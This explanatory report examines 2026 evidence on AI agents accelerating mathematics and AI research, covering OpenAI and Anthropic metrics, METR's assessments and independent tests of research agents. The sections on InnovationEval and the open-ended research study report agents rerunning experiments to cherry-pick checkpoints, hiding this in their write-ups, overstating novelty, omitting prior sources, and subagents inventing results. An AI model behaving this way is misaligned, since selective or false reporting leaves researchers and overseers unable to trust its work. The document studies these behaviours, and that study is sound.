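In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the output into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because a family can hold several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

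Sawhney had gone back and forth with GPT-5, starting from other people's ideas. Nearly all of OpenAI's newer results each came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much help they contained. It also made exceptions to its usual procedure for some of the most prominent results. For example, people edited the write-up of a result on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

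Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, the kind of error that Lean catches, and revised fourteen others.

Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the written definitions and premises, but it can't check that these mean what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but mistakenly defines "even" as "divisible by 4". Lean will accept the proof, since the sum of two multiples of 4 is a multiple of 4, but this is a different theorem. A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, although that is much less work than reading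 the whole proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so it would have accepted Alon's proof from GPT-5.

The manuscripts include claimed solutions to famous problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, but mathematicians had not confirmed these solutions when the manuscripts appeared. OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the manuscripts. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), this consultation was not an endorsement. The group has asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematics problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

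### A society of agents, judged by AI

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 35 research groups ran an experiment on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing scientific papers. About 900 AI agents proposed hypotheses, wrote code, ran computational experiments and reviewed one another's papers. They produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages, and one group set up a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. People chose the general topics, the models and the budgets.

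Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by people, without being told which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, gives the average scores out of 10:

| | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
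| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high marks for rigour don't mean much on their own. AI judges may prefer the way AI systems write, and the style is still visible when the author's name is hidden. A judge who only reads a paper can also miss a lot, because the paper can list every control and hedge every claim while the underlying code does something else. In the same experiment, according to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, agents' reviews of one another's manuscripts did not guarantee accuracy. Following up important criticisms by re-running code and comparing data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. A reviewer had already found a serious problem in all 156, so the error rate across all 936 studies may be much lower.

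Other tests of AI reviewers also give mixed results. The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, includes a reviewer whose decisions its developers compared with past decisions at a large conference. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports a balanced accuracy of 66% to 69%, which is the average of the accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers. Guessing would score 50%. At another conference, EMNLP 2026, authors rated AI reviews of their own submissions. Torres (2026), in *No. 033* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, summarises reports that the reviews were good at describing a paper's strengths but poor at catching technical errors. If the alphaXiv judges share this weakness, they probably overrated the rigour of both groups, by an unknown amount for each.

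The lower scores for novelty are easier to believe, because a judge that favours AI writing in general would raise the agents' novelty scores too, and the agents still scored lower than people. The true gap may be larger than the 0.4-point difference. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced new concepts, compared with 89% of those by people. The organisers noticed that the agents tended to pick familiar topics and make small changes to existing tests.

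It is less clear how independently the agents worked, because the research groups themselves reported how much they had intervened. The organisers' report has also not been peer reviewed.

### Why proofs come before experiments

Mathematics has a great advantage over most sciences because, when a proof is written in Lean, a computer does much of the checking that would otherwise take an expert days or months. A model can then make many attempts, and people need to look only at those that pass. Developers can also use the check to reward the model during training.

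Torres describes a molecular biology benchmark of 65 tasks in cloning, the copying and assembling of pieces of DNA. On the tasks that asked for a laboratory protocol, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 30.6% of the time with one attempt and 72% with ten. The second figure would be the more important one to a biologist if a computer could reliably pick out the working protocol. Without such a check, she may have to try several of the ten plausible protocols at the bench. The models typically got the individual steps right but failed to combine them into a working protocol.

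Experiments also take time that faster reasoning cannot save. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who contributed to the GPT-5 collection, showed GPT-5 Pro data on immune cells that his laboratory had exposed to a sugar-like drug. In 17 minutes it suggested a mechanism his team had not thought of and experiments to test it. In the original experiment, the cells had to grow for two weeks after the treatment, and repeating it with new drugs would take about as long.

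Unutmaz could judge some of GPT-5 Pro's suggestions immediately because his laboratory had already run those experiments. The model correctly predicted the outcome of one unpublished experiment. It also proposed one that his team had described in a preprint, so that suggestion may have come from its training data. Nobody had run the most important experiments it suggested, and the proposed mechanism remains a hypothesis until someone does.

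Even when all the data are on a computer, people and models have to interpret them. According to Torres, thirty agents tried to replicate one published study of bacterial genes and analysed it in eighteen incompatible ways. No existing tool can check which analysis is right the way Lean can check a mathematical proof, and the choice may depend on how the original team collected the samples.

Mathematicians still have plenty to read even when proofs are formally checked. In September 2026 the main preprint server for mathematics received 75% more submissions than a year earlier, and it has since limited each person to two a month. Leading probability journals have suspended submissions. Some mathematicians are now simplifying OpenAI's proofs. Kevin Barreto, for example, got the proof of a number-theory result down to three pages. A short proof helps people see why a result is true, even when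 Lean can establish that the long version is correct.

### What is left on whole laboratories

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had released it in November 2024. The paper described a company that gave more than a thousand materials scientists access to an AI tool in random order, and reported that they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It drew wide attention because it seemed to offer direct evidence of AI's effect on an entire research organisation, measuring final results as well as the speed of a task. Given MIT's statement, its figures are not evidence either way about whether AI makes laboratories more productive.

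Most of the remaining work covers single tasks and demonstrations. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, describes most studies of language models in catalyst research as proofs of concept, with narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and a lot of human oversight.

Laboratory automation has moved on since people carried Coscientist's plates. According to Torres, a system called AutoDNA ran DNA experiments of more than 11,000 steps on over 20 types of instrument, while people only restocked the chemicals. It finished protocols 3.2 times as fast by doing steps in parallel. This may be a big gain for a laboratory that spends most of its time waiting for protocols to finish. If they account for 40% of the time a project takes, and the rest stays as it was, the laboratory completes projects

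1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3.2) ≈ 1.4

times as fast. It would gain more if the faster protocols also let its scientists abandon bad ideas sooner, which is something that a trial of whole laboratories could measure and a test of single protocols cannot.

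## What OpenAI and Anthropic measure in their own research

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from their records of what their researchers and AI agents do. These figures cover whole organisations doing AI R&D, so they bear more directly on the pace of AI development than a trial with open-source programmers does. But they are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because there is no comparison group working without AI and each company decides what to count.

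### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

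The definition is loose, because "under human direction" could describe a researcher who writes one instruction and comes back two days later, or one who corrects the agent every half hour. OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed are more informative.

These data come from tasks that researchers gave to coding agents during their work. OpenAI uses another AI agent to classify each task as a success or a failure, leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain, and groups the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. By contrast, METR bases its time horizon on the time people actually took.

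Leaving out the uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 40 as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain. The measured success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The excluded tasks are probably not a random sample. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis was sensible, and agents do better on work that is easy to check. The published rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

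Errors in estimated task length matter less for the trend in success rates. If the estimates are always twice the true length, the success rate reported for four-hour tasks is really the rate for two-hour tasks, but any increase in that rate over time is still real.

OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these interventions are weak evidence of how well people understood the work, since someone who steps in may have read the code or may only have noticed that the output looked wrong.

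In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

### Success without help

OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

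These figures don't clearly answer Naam, because they count only successes without help, while the successes in the September report included tasks where people had helped. If agents succeeded on 60 of every 100 tasks in both March and October, but needed help with 37 of the 60 in March and only 14 in October, overall success would be flat while success without help doubled from 23% to 46%. Naam could therefore have been right about overall success even if the agents were becoming much more useful. The November measure is better for judging the pace of research, because a researcher who no longer has to step in can spend that time on something else.

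It still doesn't follow that the agents became twice as good. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports, OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This could make a big difference, because success varies so much between tasks. The following rates come from Infobae and from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

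| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

If a quarter of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are inference code, agents complete 38.5% of them. If half are monitoring, agents complete 52% without having improved at either kind of task. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, whose September report found that researchers' use of agents had grown notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two tasks at the top of the table.

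An opposite bias lowers the success rate, because researchers will give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating longer and more high-level work, and sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this. The agents have probably improved a good deal, but the headline figures don't show how much. Tracking each type of task separately would remove most of the problem.

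The uneven rates also limit what agents can do on their own. Suppose a project needs one task of each type in the table, and failures are independent. The chance that agents complete all five without help is

0.79 × 0.72 × 0.35 × 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 1.4%

or about one project in 70. Real failures are probably not independent, and a failed task may need only a small correction. But a person will have to step in on nearly every project of this kind, even though agents complete almost half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range.

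This also shows that the definition of the research intern is undemanding. A system can meet it by handling tasks of several days under a person's direction, even if it completes on its own only 35% of tasks shorter than a working day.

### Money and running time

OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents, valuing that usage at the prices it charges outside customers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day. According to TechRadar, the median rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Researchers at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 worth a day in October, up from $11,000 a month earlier.

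At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 a year. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the true cost is probably lower. But the computing power could have run experiments or served customers, and a company would be unlikely to give up so much of it for a tool it thought useless. The spending is weaker evidence that the last few hundred dollars of use each day are worthwhile, because a researcher who doesn't pay the bill has little reason to stop an agent that is only slightly helpful.

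The figures for running time need more care. In the September report, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The update gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Agents also run at weekends. If researchers work five days a week and 5.7 is an average over all of them, the comparable figure is

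5.7 × 7/5 ≈ 8

so agent time relative to human time grew about 2.6-fold in two months.

Eight agent-workdays may produce more or less than eight human workdays. An agent may spend most of the day waiting while it monitors a training run, or spend the day on an approach that fails, but agents often work several times as fast as people on tasks they can do. Running time is an input to research, and converting it into research output requires knowing what the agents achieved.

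OpenAI also measures activity. Its researchers are writing code faster, and in August those who ran experiments ran more of them per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power has grown a lot since then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI's help desks offer a small piece of evidence that may be more trustworthy, because nobody set them up to measure AI. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Posts in one of the main technical support channels have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Agents seem to have replaced some of this help, which saves time for the people who asked and the people who answered.

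Another episode from the September report suggests that this may not lead to equally fast progress. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, and researchers quickly put about 85% of the freed computing power to other uses. They apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. If so, agents that prepare more experiments mostly add to the backlog, as in the hypothetical laboratory with five engineers. A week of unusual restrictions is weak evidence, but it fits OpenAI's warning that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

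### Giving up colleagues to keep the agents

For the November update, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their access to frontier coding agents. According to iXBT, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

One can turn these answers into a rough estimate of uplift. Someone who would give up 40% of a team, but no more, thinks that 60 people with agents achieve as much as 100 without them. The agents then make each person worth

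100 / 60 ≈ 1.7

people. By the same reasoning, 70 units of computing power with agents are worth 100 without, so the agents are worth about 43% more computing power.

These figures are much smaller than the gains people report when asked directly. If the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff gave METR were right in the same sense, they should be willing to give up as many as 11 of every 12 colleagues. The two companies use different models, so their answers aren't exactly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in questions. Thinking about losing colleagues reminds people of everything colleagues do besides writing code, such as noticing that an experiment makes no sense. Technical workers surveyed by METR likewise gave lower estimates for value than for speed.

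The answers to OpenAI's survey are still guesses about a hypothetical choice. Researchers have arranged their work around agents, so losing them for three months might be more disruptive than never having had them, which would make the agents look more valuable than they are. The estimate could instead be too low if people imagined falling back on an older agent, because they would then be valuing only the difference between the two. People may also want to keep agents because they make work more pleasant, as METR's programmers did even though the tools slowed them down.

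Infobae reports a second poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Because the result was nearly unanimous, the preference is probably real, but the poll did not measure how strong it is.

OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the November update, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every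 idea.

This evidence is only a handful of recollections, and it's hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long conversation. But it bears more directly on automated research than spending or running time does. In these accounts, agents mostly carry out ideas rather than supply them, though this may be starting to change. OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than agents at choosing which ideas to test, but one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

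### When Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how people and AI divide research and development work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At the "collaborates" level, AI and a person share the work. Bodkin and colleagues explain that at the higher "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises and corrects the AI and approves the result.

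By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher.

The change behind the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may have been large, but a scale with levels exaggerates changes near the boundary between them. If Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, the index would rise from 0% to 100% after a modest improvement, because "leads" requires Claude to do most of the task. Real tasks vary more than this, so the effect would be weaker. The scale can also hide progress, because the index would not change if Claude went from doing 60% of each task it leads to doing 90%.

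The amount of work may also have changed. Suppose a team leads all 100 of its tasks, then gets an agent that runs 35 small experiments nobody would have bothered with before. The agent now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but it has taken over none of the team's original work. The extra experiments may still be useful.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This is understandable, since people could hardly rate so much work by hand, but it adds another source of error. A model that rates too generously would inflate the figures for both months and might still get the trend roughly right. The trend becomes doubtful if its ratings also depend on how confidently an agent describes its work, because newer models may write more convincing summaries.

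OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared. Anthropic's figure is a share of the work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. An agent could have the same success rate whether it received 5% or 95% of the laboratory's work.

Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic's figure would be the same whether a person specified every line or only glanced at the result before approving it, because it measures only who typed the code.

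The amount of code might seem more useful than the share, but it is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR considers what would happen if the work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, so that every unit of research needed fixed amounts of both. If coding took a share *f* of researchers' time before AI, then even instant coding could raise total code output by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

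which is 2 if coding took half the time. A company whose code output rises by much more than this has evidence that the bottleneck isn't strict. Its researchers may have found ways to replace thinking with code, for example by testing ten ideas instead of working out which one is best. They may also be producing code that contributes very little. The GitHub developers who made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases are a warning that the second possibility is real. Kwa says that the model's assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree with them.

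### Four times, then twelve

*When AI builds itself* also reports that Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x. Even if this is accurate, the company's models would improve much less than four times as fast, because people's output is only one input to progress. According to The Indian Express, the autumn figure of 12 was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

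In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI.

Comparing two AI models may be easier than comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

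This design avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial with programmers, because nobody has to work without AI. If METR repeated it with each new generation of models, it could multiply the results to estimate the gain over several generations, though errors would multiply too. The study used only one task, and that task had a clear numerical score, which is where AI helps most. The result doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff were right about their own doubling, which concerned newer models and all kinds of work. It makes gains of that size between models seem plausible, at least for this kind of work, but it doesn't support the total of 12.

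### Are the models improving faster?

If agents speed up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. Both companies track this with versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but OpenAI uses a different set of benchmarks, so the difference may not be real. A 17% difference seems very modest next to an 11-fold increase in agent time.

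However, most of the increase in agent time is too recent to have much effect on the average. About fifteen months passed between August 2025 and the update. If progress continued at 14 points a year for the first twelve and a half months and then doubled for the last two and a half, the average would be

(12.5 × 14 + 2.5 × 28) / 15 ≈ 16.3

points a year. OpenAI's figure therefore fits a slight acceleration over the whole period, a sudden doubling since the end of the summer, or no acceleration plus a difference in benchmarks. It also takes time to turn research into a finished model, so any recent gain may not be visible yet. On this measure Naam's scepticism survives the November update better than it does on the success rates.

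Anthropic's figures suggest a larger change, but for months the company did not call it a doubling due to AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a substantial speed-up of less than 2x, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

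METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This estimate does not conflict with the finding on Opus 5.5, because it covers the total acceleration, including any not caused by AI. METR judged that AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

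The benchmark estimate is that progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused at least half of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one, which is a large effect but less than a doubling. At the upper end of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 1.9 to 2.8, so AI alone may well have doubled the pace. Anthropic's finding was therefore defensible in September, but by November "no doubling" had become a poor summary of how fast its models were improving.

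Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Because the estimates are so close to a factor of two, small choices about the baseline or which causes to count can determine whether the company has crossed the threshold.

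Both companies also have reasons to prefer certain results. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits if they look useful. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as the September report. Evidence of rapid progress also strengthens that case. Anthropic has similar reasons to report large gains, but it avoids questions about crossing its own threshold if the figure is below two. These incentives don't show that either company misreported anything, but they are a good reason to want outsiders to check the results.

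METR's assessment was a fairly deep check of this kind. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses and staff surveys, and conducted about fifteen interviews. The unreleased models were important because someone who looks only at public releases could reasonably conclude that little had changed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimated acceleration was about 1.7 in an earlier system card and rose to about 1.9 once newer internal models were included.

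Readers can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

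That concern applies to some measurements more than others. Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to disclose how fast the efficiency of their algorithms is growing, how they divide their research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Describing the algorithms could help a competitor, but a company could publish the share of its advances that came from AI without describing any of them.

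## Independent tests of whether agents can do a whole research project

OpenAI reports that its agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A research project consists of many such tasks and also requires choosing an approach, noticing when it has failed and deciding when the evidence is good enough. In 2026 several groups outside the large AI companies gave agents whole projects and graded the results.

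### Inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a machine-learning technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent human paper the agent has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. The human paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model attempts a problem and then gets feedback that helps locate the mistake, such as an error message. Training then pushes the model towards what it would have written with that feedback from the start.

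Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips used for training). The agents had no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code and run the experiments, continuing until they succeeded or gave up.

They started from a strong existing training method, the baseline. Their results can be expressed as a share of SDPO's improvement over it:

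share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Suppose the baseline scores 50 points and SDPO scores 60. A method that scores 53.5 then achieves 35% of the gain.

Sol achieved 35% of the gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. This gave it more time to improve the model before final scoring, and the baseline might also have improved with a few extra hours. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope. This reduced Sol's result to 15% of the gain, or a score of 51.5 in the example.

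Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline.

However, Epoch chose a paper whose method worked, so it compared each agent with a successful human attempt, which is harder to match than an average one. Most ideas for improving how models are trained presumably do worse than SDPO. Epoch also used only one paper, and agents might do better or worse on another.

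### How a useless method gets a good score

Neither agent reported its results straightforwardly. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated training runs with almost no changes, so that random variation could make a useless method look better.

Suppose a method has no effect, so its runs average 50 points, the same as the baseline. Chance still moves each score a little, so five runs might score 49.1, 50.6, 48.8, 51.7 and 49.8. Their average is 50, but an agent that reports only the best run can claim 51.7, an apparent gain of 1.7 points, or 17% of SDPO's gain.

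More runs make the false gain larger. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 points above the true mean, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Running the winning version several more times and averaging only the new scores would make the gain disappear. Giving the baseline the same number of attempts would also expose it.

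The agents' transcripts show that they recognised how picking their best runs affects the result, which people who do the same sometimes fail to realise. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye consider this likely to be reward hacking, but they could not tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour.

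Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of the work. They described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods that, as their reasoning showed, the agents had built on. Nothing in this was directly untrue, so besides checking each sentence for errors, a reader had to find out which runs the agent had left out and where its ideas came from.

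### Models that already knew the answer

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch therefore couldn't test whether they would come up with the paper's idea, but it could still test whether they could make it work.

Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when it presented the method, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original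 SDPO result.

Execution seems to be a problem too, because supplying the idea did not close the gap. This evidence is weaker for Astra and Fable 5.1, because a model may remember a paper's main idea but forget details that matter. The test with Fable 5 is cleaner, but papers often leave out small choices that affect the result, so a human engineer working from the text might also fall short at first.

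Memorisation is a risk for any test that uses published research. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five conference papers, removed the proposed methods from their code and had agents try to beat strong human baselines. In one run an agent beat a published solution, but agents could not do this reliably. A single success could come from skill, luck or memory. Newer models may also have memorised Epoch's target, so repeating that test properly will require a fresh paper for each generation of models.

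### Two questions from unpublished papers

SDPO gave the agents in InnovationEval a score to aim for, but many research questions have no agreed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The graders have spent months on the question, and the agent cannot look up the answer.

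Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs and full internet access.

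The authors rejected both resulting papers. The one on personas got a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the one on tables got a 1.

However, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did better than the study's collaborators had expected. Of the eleven who answered a question about this, nine had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

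The agents had trouble deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

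Small tests produce the opposite error to picking the best run, because they make real effects disappear. Suppose an agent has three good ideas, and its quick test detects a real effect only 30% of the time. The chance that it rejects all three is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

so about a third of the time it would conclude that nothing works. The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection moved them on to something less interesting.

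The agents could send drafts to a reviewer agent that saw only the paper, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, including the use of hand-picked examples, but mixed serious objections with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could help train better research agents, but because both papers were bad, we can't tell from the study whether the reviewer was good or would reject any paper.

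The study found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up marketable claims when experiments contradicted those claims, and they supplied code to reproduce their results. The main agents delegated parts of the work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agents had instructions to double-check and caught the problem each time.

This is very different from what Epoch found. The two studies used different models and gave agents different incentives. In InnovationEval, an agent could raise its score by rerunning the same thing, whereas a lucky result would have done little to impress an expert reading a whole paper. The incentives are a plausible explanation for the different findings, but neither study tested it.

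### Was it the agents or the test?

The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had six days for work that had taken the authors months, and they had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. The software bug made one agent restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and they lost their accumulated context each time.

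Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of resources does not convincingly explain their failure. The software alone did not cause it either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. Sol found the kind of real dataset that the first agent had mostly done without, but its experiments were again too small to settle the question, and it made no novel contribution. Unlike the earlier agents, it spent its budget too quickly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

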